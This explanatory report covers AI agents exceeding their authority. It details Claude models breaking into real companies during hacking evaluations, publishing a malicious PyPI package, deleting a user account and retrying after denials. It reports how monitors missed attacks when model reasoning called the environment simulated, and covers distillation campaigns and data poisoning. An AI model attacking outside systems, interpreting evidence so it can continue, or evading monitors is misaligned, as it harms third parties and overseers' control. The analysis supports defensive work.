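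Automated reviewers also have trouble with unclear instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority after deliberately ambiguous requests. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop tool calls from destroying live systems, but they did not stop this deletion.

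Blocking one command may not end the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way after a user denies permission. A guard then also has to recognise the next command, which may use a different tool or a script. Railway would refuse a deletion request made with a token that lacks deletion rights, however the agent sent it.

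## Claude models attack real systems during security tests

At PocketOS, an agent doing test work deleted live data because it found a token that also worked on the live system. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that Anthropic had given them. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, through a connection left open by mistake.

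Developers use such exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be before they release it. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret, called the flag. The company Irregular built the environments for all four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models also ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do unhindered.

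Other developers and testers have had similar incidents. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

### What the models did

| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
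|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
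| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model identified a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by mistake and couldn't end the task | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs against the same company, and the table describes the most aggressive one. The other incidents were single runs. Each of the seven runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

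Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. This model published its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional target to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided the internet it had reached was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that test new packages for malicious code. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

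Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company and carried on. When Anthropic's researchers later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Its main reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the name matched.

The internal model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later it found a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. That may have been luck, because when the researchers repeatedly restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts.

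In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, saying Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, withdraws much of this explanation. It faults the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account.

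### The same command on a closed and an open network

A model that logs in with a stolen password during a sealed exercise is doing what the developer asked, but the same command on the open internet is an attack on a stranger. The two commands can be identical because a good exercise imitates real systems. The network determines whether the command reaches a practice machine or a real business.

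A classifier that reads only the command therefore can't tell an exercise from an attack. The command's results contain more evidence, such as the responding site's security certificate. But Anthropic points out that exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real isn't clear proof of an attack. The internal model also found signs suggesting an exercise, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed the internet. Someone who could inspect the network's configuration could have settled the question without these clues.

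Permission was a second missing fact in the Opus 4.7 case. The model already took its target for a real company, and real companies do hire people to attack their systems. Anthropic tested how much each fact mattered by editing the transcript just before the attack and running the model again:

- With no edit, the model acted against the company in about 69% of runs.
- With a registration record showing that the business was years old, it did so in about 67%.
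- With a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, it did so in about 23%, and nearly always only read data.
- With a note from the operator prohibiting access, it never did.

More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. A monitor would need the same information, which a tool call seldom contains.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

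Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had found the first three incidents by the next day. At first it could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

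Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

As in Anthropic's weapons safeguards, a check that used little compute selected the few cases that needed a more compute-intensive one. The attacks occurred in seven of 481 million runs, or about one in 69 million.

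The result is good evidence that those transcripts contain no other attack of this size, but the first stage could detect internet access only if that access left a trace in the text. Logs of the network's outgoing connections would record it more directly, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

### When more history led to worse judgement

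A monitor that sees more is usually more likely to detect harm, but the Mythos 5 incident is an exception. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident, without any history, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. After 72%, it treated the result as part of the simulation, and after the other 27%, it did not address whether the result was real.

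The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model only volunteered its opinions. But when the original took a position, it chose simulation about 70 times as often as reality. The gap was smaller for the internal model during its long deliberation. Fresh copies classed 66% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had classed 31% that way.

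The fresh copies also hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. That may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the model's answers changed during the run while the statement stayed the same. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. It almost never acknowledged this by the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

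Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity makes it more likely to keep going. In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

The best possible classifier would ignore any history that worsened its judgement, but Mythos 5 did not. Its history contained hours of its own arguments for continuing, which seem to have outweighed the new evidence.

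The 79% detection rate alone doesn't show that an operator should give monitors only single tool results, because Anthropic gives no matching false-positive rate for results from a sealed exercise. A copy that called every realistic-looking result real would have scored 100% on this test but been useless as a monitor. Still, an independent reading of each result would have given the operator a reason to check the network.

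### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through its monitors to find out which would have responded. It did not include the Opus 4.6 incident, which it had found much later.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers, reading only the actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
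| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged after the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers normally stop customers from using Claude to hack others. They would have ended all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when the researchers ran the classifiers on the actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

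Many of those flags came before the model reached the internet, while it was still following Anthropic's instructions. The classifiers could catch the attacks without knowing where the commands would go because they block hacking of any target, much as the weapons classifiers block recipes for everyone. But blocking all hacking also makes legitimate testing impossible. If each turn had an independent 40% chance of being flagged, an exercise would be stopped after two or three turns on average. Anthropic therefore turns the classifiers off for these evaluations, so they weren't running when the models were told to attack.

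Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code that lets the agent work without asking the user to approve every action. A classifier checks proposed actions and denies the dangerous ones, but the agent can then try something else. In limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped both models.

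Auto mode mostly failed on the internal model, perhaps because the run closely resembled a normal exercise and the classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. Security professionals need this exception, but it also lets through an attack that looks like an exercise.

Auto mode also asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, three given actions in a row would all be denied about 29% of the time for Mythos 5, but only about once in 2,900 times for the internal model. Real denials probably come in clusters, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much less likely the internal model was to trigger a question to the user.

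The offline monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

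Always removing the reasoning could make the monitor miss other attacks. It caught the internal model's attack because the model had written about the harm it had caused, and would probably have missed it otherwise. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raised an alarm. This would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms.

The offline monitor is a Claude model, so the second stage of Anthropic's transcript search may have had a similar weakness. But the search found the Mythos 5 incident again, which suggests that the second stage was less easily persuaded.

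Anthropic also tested the live blocking monitors it built after the July disclosure and reports that they catch these behaviours reliably. Their task is easier than deciding whether a target is real, because the operator has already decided that the exercise should be sealed. Any sign of internet access is therefore a fault, whoever owns the system being accessed. But Anthropic designed these monitors with the incidents in mind, so replaying the same incidents can't show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of escape, or how often they would interrupt a properly sealed exercise.

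### The measures of 31 August

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic paused its external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it put new measures in place.

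The first measure is to isolate each evaluation, which by default now has to run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model, under close supervision, look for ways out of the sandbox. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk hacking tests to more robust sandboxes.

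Isolation works even if the model is wrong about where it is, because a command that can't leave the sandbox can't harm an outsider. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But sandboxes can have flaws, and OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

Testers must also state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, the model has a reason to treat every real system as a simulation.

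The test with the reminders suggests that such an instruction helps but may become less effective during a long run. But Mythos 5 had already begun its attack when it received the reminder. An instruction at the start might be more effective, because the model would read it before making a plan.

Another rule requires testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. Two of the four models left the exercise after losing access to their targets, and Opus 4.7 left after taking more than 1,800 actions without finding the flag. A working way to give up also matters. The Opus 4.6 version tried to end its task as soon as its target became unreachable, and seven more times later, but the command didn't work. When the researchers offered the internal model a permitted exit just as it lost its target, the model took the exit every time within four turns.

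The last measure is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity by a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action before it runs. Network monitoring helps where the offline monitor is weak, because the address the model connects to stays the same even if the model claims the system is simulated.

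These rules apply to outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic follows them internally. Some evaluations can't be isolated because they need internet access. For those, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

Newer models also behave better, but not well enough to make these controls unnecessary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show how they would behave if they mistakenly concluded the same thing on the real internet.

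### METR's investigation and the European Commission's inquiries

Nearly all these findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially covers eight weeks but can be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

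METR has argued for this kind of access more generally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading AI companies' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did something their users had not wanted. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees.

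METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, from October and November, are separate from the incident investigation. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much narrower terms. It relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text, but METR could disclose the removals.

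The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the break-ins and whether they affected organisations in the EU. Its AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the EU's AI Act, it can fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

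The Act exempts research, so whether it covers these incidents is disputed. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts questioned this in October. The companies can argue that the models were taking part in tests, although the organisations the models broke into had not agreed to any test.

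## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

In the cases so far, at least one message or action did damage once it reached its target. A company can also harm an AI developer by asking the developer's model millions of ordinary questions and training a competing model on the correct answers.

There are two ways to steal a model. One is to copy its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, which gives the thief the model itself. The other, called distillation, is to train a second model on the first one's answers. This produces only an imitation, but the copier only needs a way to ask the first model questions.

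Distillation is lawful and common in other settings. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies also distil other organisations' systems in legitimate work. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, says the key distinction is whether the developer authorised the distillation. A request for a data analysis contains no evidence of whether the developer did so.

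### Three campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It said the accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that identified the company |
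|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and their use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

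Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic published a prompt that resembles those it saw. It tells Claude to act as "an expert data analyst" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Many real analysts could send the same text. The prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

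Other signals came from the accounts and their traffic rather than the wording of messages. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which suggested that a program was spreading the work among them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also switch quickly, so a fast switch is weak evidence until the accounts have been linked to each other.

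### Why linking accounts matters

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. Suppose a weak classifier flags 2% of distillation prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. These assumed rates are close because the two kinds of prompt look very similar. If flags are independent and each prompt has a probability $p$ of being flagged, an account that sends $m$ prompts gets $mp$ flags on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$.

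| | Flags if distilling | Flags if ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| One account (667 prompts) | 13, standard deviation 3.6 | 7, standard deviation 2.6 |
| 100 linked accounts (66,700 prompts) | 1,334, standard deviation 36 | 667, standard deviation 26 |

For single accounts, the flag counts of distillers and ordinary customers overlap. An operator that banned every account with ten or more flags would catch about 86% of the distillers, but would also ban about 14% of ordinary customers who sent as many prompts. For groups of 100 accounts, a threshold of 1,000 flags is nine standard deviations below the distillers' average and thirteen above the ordinary customers' average, so there would be almost no errors. The same classifier does better on groups because pooling 100 accounts makes the difference between the averages 100 times as large but the standard deviations only ten times as large.

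Treating the flags as independent is a simplification. A campaign reuses templates, so a classifier that misses one prompt will probably miss its variants. If the flags on any two prompts in a group had a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviations for 100 accounts would grow about eightfold, to roughly 300 and 210. Even the best threshold would then misjudge about one group in ten.

The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average of 667. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or thousands per account. In a later campaign, which Anthropic described in September, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 56 per account. At the assumed rates, 56 requests would produce on average one flag for a distilling account and about half a flag for an ordinary one.

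### Finding the accounts that belong together

The calculation assumes that the operator knows which hundred accounts to pool. Shared payment cards and network addresses can identify them, but a careful attacker avoids reusing these. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much an operator could still learn from the queries alone.

The test added 50 colluding accounts, each no busier than a typical user, to real chat logs. The monitor summarised the topics of each account's queries and looked for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual in the same way. In weeks not used to design it, the monitor caught campaigns built from public datasets 86 to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost nothing. Attackers could hide better by mixing in natural prompts,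 but the most robust version of the monitor still caught them in 50 to 96% of weeks.

These results probably don't carry over to a large service. Colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in the test, but 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms.

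Innocent groups also set a limit that better engineering can't remove. When three or ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer might to compare AI models, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation. Suppose groups that behave exactly like a campaign appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$. Then

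$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the operator can detect at most 5% of campaigns. Single messages pose the same problem when both harmful and harmless users send them.

Timing gives the operator evidence that doesn't depend on wording. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a program whose workers take turns using a pool of accounts. Each worker waits for an answer before it sends the next request. If $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$, the monitor calculates

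$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}.$$

Suppose 40 accounts are each busy a fifth of the time. If they belong to unrelated people, the variance of each is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, the variance of the total is $40 \times 0.16 = 6.4$, and $R$ is 1. The number of busy accounts averages eight but often varies by two or three. If eight workers share the accounts and hardly pause between requests, the number is almost always eight, and $R$ is close to 0.

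Timing was most useful for extending a list of suspect accounts. Starting from 20% of the accounts in a pool, Khilar could rank the rest above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00 for several kinds of dispatching program. An attacker can avoid this by giving each worker its own account, but doing so can reduce the work done to 55–61% if usage limits are tight.

One pool in the test belonged to a legitimate company that split a queue of jobs among several of its own accounts, and the pool looked exactly like a distillation campaign. Timing can show that accounts share software but not what they do with the answers, so the operator has to know something about the customer, such as whether it is a verified business that gave notice of this traffic.

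### Requests for hidden reasoning

Some distillation prompts show their purpose, especially those that try to extract the reasoning Claude writes before its answer. This reasoning makes good training material. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"), reports an experiment by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

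According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write its reasoning between text tags before it answered. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. Such requests contain wording that a message-level classifier can look for, though some honest requests for step-by-step answers resemble them.

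Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against such attempts, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 they have also had to pay for blocked requests. Customers whom the classifier blocks by mistake also pay, and Anthropic acknowledges this, according to 许.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods include both the classifier and restrictions on access to the model's reasoning, so the estimate doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. Anthropic also can't count harvesting that it doesn't notice.

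### Relayed and purchased conversations

The 300,000 requests that Moonshot sent through 5,380 accounts came from its own customers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because real people wrote these requests, a monitor that reads only queries may be unable to distinguish them from other traffic.

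A company can also buy logged conversations. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training data included exchanges from third-party vendors, whose sources had logged what people asked Claude through other applications. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, and the copying began only when the logs were sold, so neither their messages nor their accounts needed to look unusual. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that purchased conversations are an elusive route. Contracts that forbid resellers from keeping transcripts would address this route more directly than a classifier, if the developer could enforce them.

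### The advisory of 8 September

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but they did not accuse it of directing the work.

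Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's embassy, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Martindale reported that China later warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

The numbers of exchanges and accounts come mainly from Anthropic, and SCSP treats them as allegations without independent verification. In June Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, and by September it put the total for May to July at over 151 million. US developers are themselves accused of taking material without permission, and CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them over training data. That dispute affects how much sympathy the developers get, but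 not what an operator can detect.

The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. At the rates assumed above, this could affect 14% of ordinary customers if the operator judged accounts one at a time.

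It is also unclear how well altering answers prevents distillation. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined one such method in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and found that its success depended on assumptions about how many queries attackers can make, what other data they have, and how they can use the service.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the operator to suspect anyone. Language models generate text partly at random, so 50 accounts that send the same question normally get 50 independent answers. The method makes the random choices for similar questions from different accounts depend on each other. Each customer still gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities, but a distiller who collects answers from all 50 accounts learns less than they would from independent answers. The method would presumably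 help less if the distiller never sent similar questions from two accounts.

### Shared evidence and identity checks

A defence at one company can move the campaign to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Evidence from other companies can help identify the culprits, as it did for Anthropic in some of the February cases. The agencies want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare activity across their services.

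The most useful evidence for linking accounts, such as network addresses and payment details, can also identify innocent people. If one company shares a false match, a customer could lose access to several services at once. Hashing card numbers before sharing them gives less protection than it seems to. The first six digits of a 16-digit card identify the issuer, and the last can be calculated from the others. Someone who knows the first six therefore has only a billion combinations to try, and a computer can hash them all quickly. Companies can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, but then they have to protect the key.

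Investigating relays can expose information about people who never chose to use Claude. The requests that Anthropic traced to Moonshot and DeepSeek contained surveillance data, a company's internal documents and working passwords. Traffic from the phone maker Xiaomi included the names and contact details of hundreds of its users. The three companies exposed this information by forwarding it, but Anthropic's investigators then learned about it too.

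Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to replace. Anthropic can require verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. Customers must then provide personal information that could be stolen, and someone with a good reason for anonymity may have to stop using the service. Checking only suspicious accounts exposes fewer people to these risks than checking everyone. But proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and the rightful owner of such a key would pass the check.

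### Theft of the weights

A thief can copy a model's weights without sending the model a message. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. A classifier on LLaMA's prompts and replies could not have detected the leak, because nobody had to prompt the model to copy its files. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it could not recover the copies people had already made.

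Meta had sent the model's weights to outside researchers, so it depended on every recipient to protect them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders use the model only through questions and answers. It can also restrict which employees may read the weights, require a second person to approve any copy, and log each access. These controls apply both to insiders and to hackers with an insider's password.

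The size of the weight files can also make theft easier to notice. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out in about 17 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 29 hours, which gives someone time to notice. The limit would hardly affect individual answers, since 500 tokens are only about two kilobytes. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

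A thief could cut the transfer to about seven hours by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the developer still needs physical security and the second person's approval.

### Metering use

Distillation falls under OWASP's entry on Unbounded Consumption. A distiller, an attacker who floods a service and an agent stuck in a loop can all use far more computing power than the operator planned for, whatever their messages contain. The operator can detect this by metering each account's requests, tokens and costs.

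A check on one message can stop an enormous prompt, but it can't always predict how much a short one will cost. If a user asks an agent to correct every file in an archive and keep going until no errors remain, the cost depends on the archive and on whether the agent ever succeeds. A limit on time or spending stops the agent even if errors remain.

Per-account limits are less effective against distillation. At 50 requests a day each, 24,000 accounts could still make 1.2 million requests daily and reach 16 million in about two weeks. The limit makes the campaign more expensive because the attacker needs more accounts, but the operator also has to count requests across linked accounts to see the total.

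The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription. The second can be a sign that a team is sharing a subscription meant for one person. A legitimate business may also reach its limit on the day it launches a product, so it needs a quick way to explain its usage and get a higher limit.

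Customers can also set a monthly budget on their API keys, which limits how much a thief can do with a stolen one. An alert when spending suddenly rises may be a customer's first sign of the theft.

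## Poisoned training data: the Pravda network and the 250-document experiment

Training text largely determines how a new model will behave, which is why distillers collect a model's answers. It also makes data poisoning possible: an attacker can change a model's behaviour by tampering with its training text. The effect appears later, in the model's conversations with other people, and the poisoner never has to send the model a message.

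An attacker can try to poison the data a language model learns from during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, which outside contractors often supply.

### A news network with few readers

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in several languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

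Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly exists to shape the answers of language models. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

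### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025, they reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in a test based on 15 false stories. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

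*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much smaller effect in an April 2025 test. Four chatbots supported a false claim in 5% of 416 answers and cited a Pravda site in 8%, usually with some warning. The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

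The 5% figure is uncertain. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each asked 32 times, so a single prompt on which every chatbot failed would have added almost eight percentage points. Three of the prompts concerned claims that a chatbot can easily reject because major news outlets had widely debunked them.

The study attributes most of the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the answers that cited Pravda responded to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. But a propagandist can deliberately create a data void by inventing an event, because reliable outlets seldom report that something didn't happen.

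*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested such topics. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to presenting it as settled fact.

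Other recent tests gave lower figures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims of various kinds more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In July, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six chatbots with 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots correctly debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

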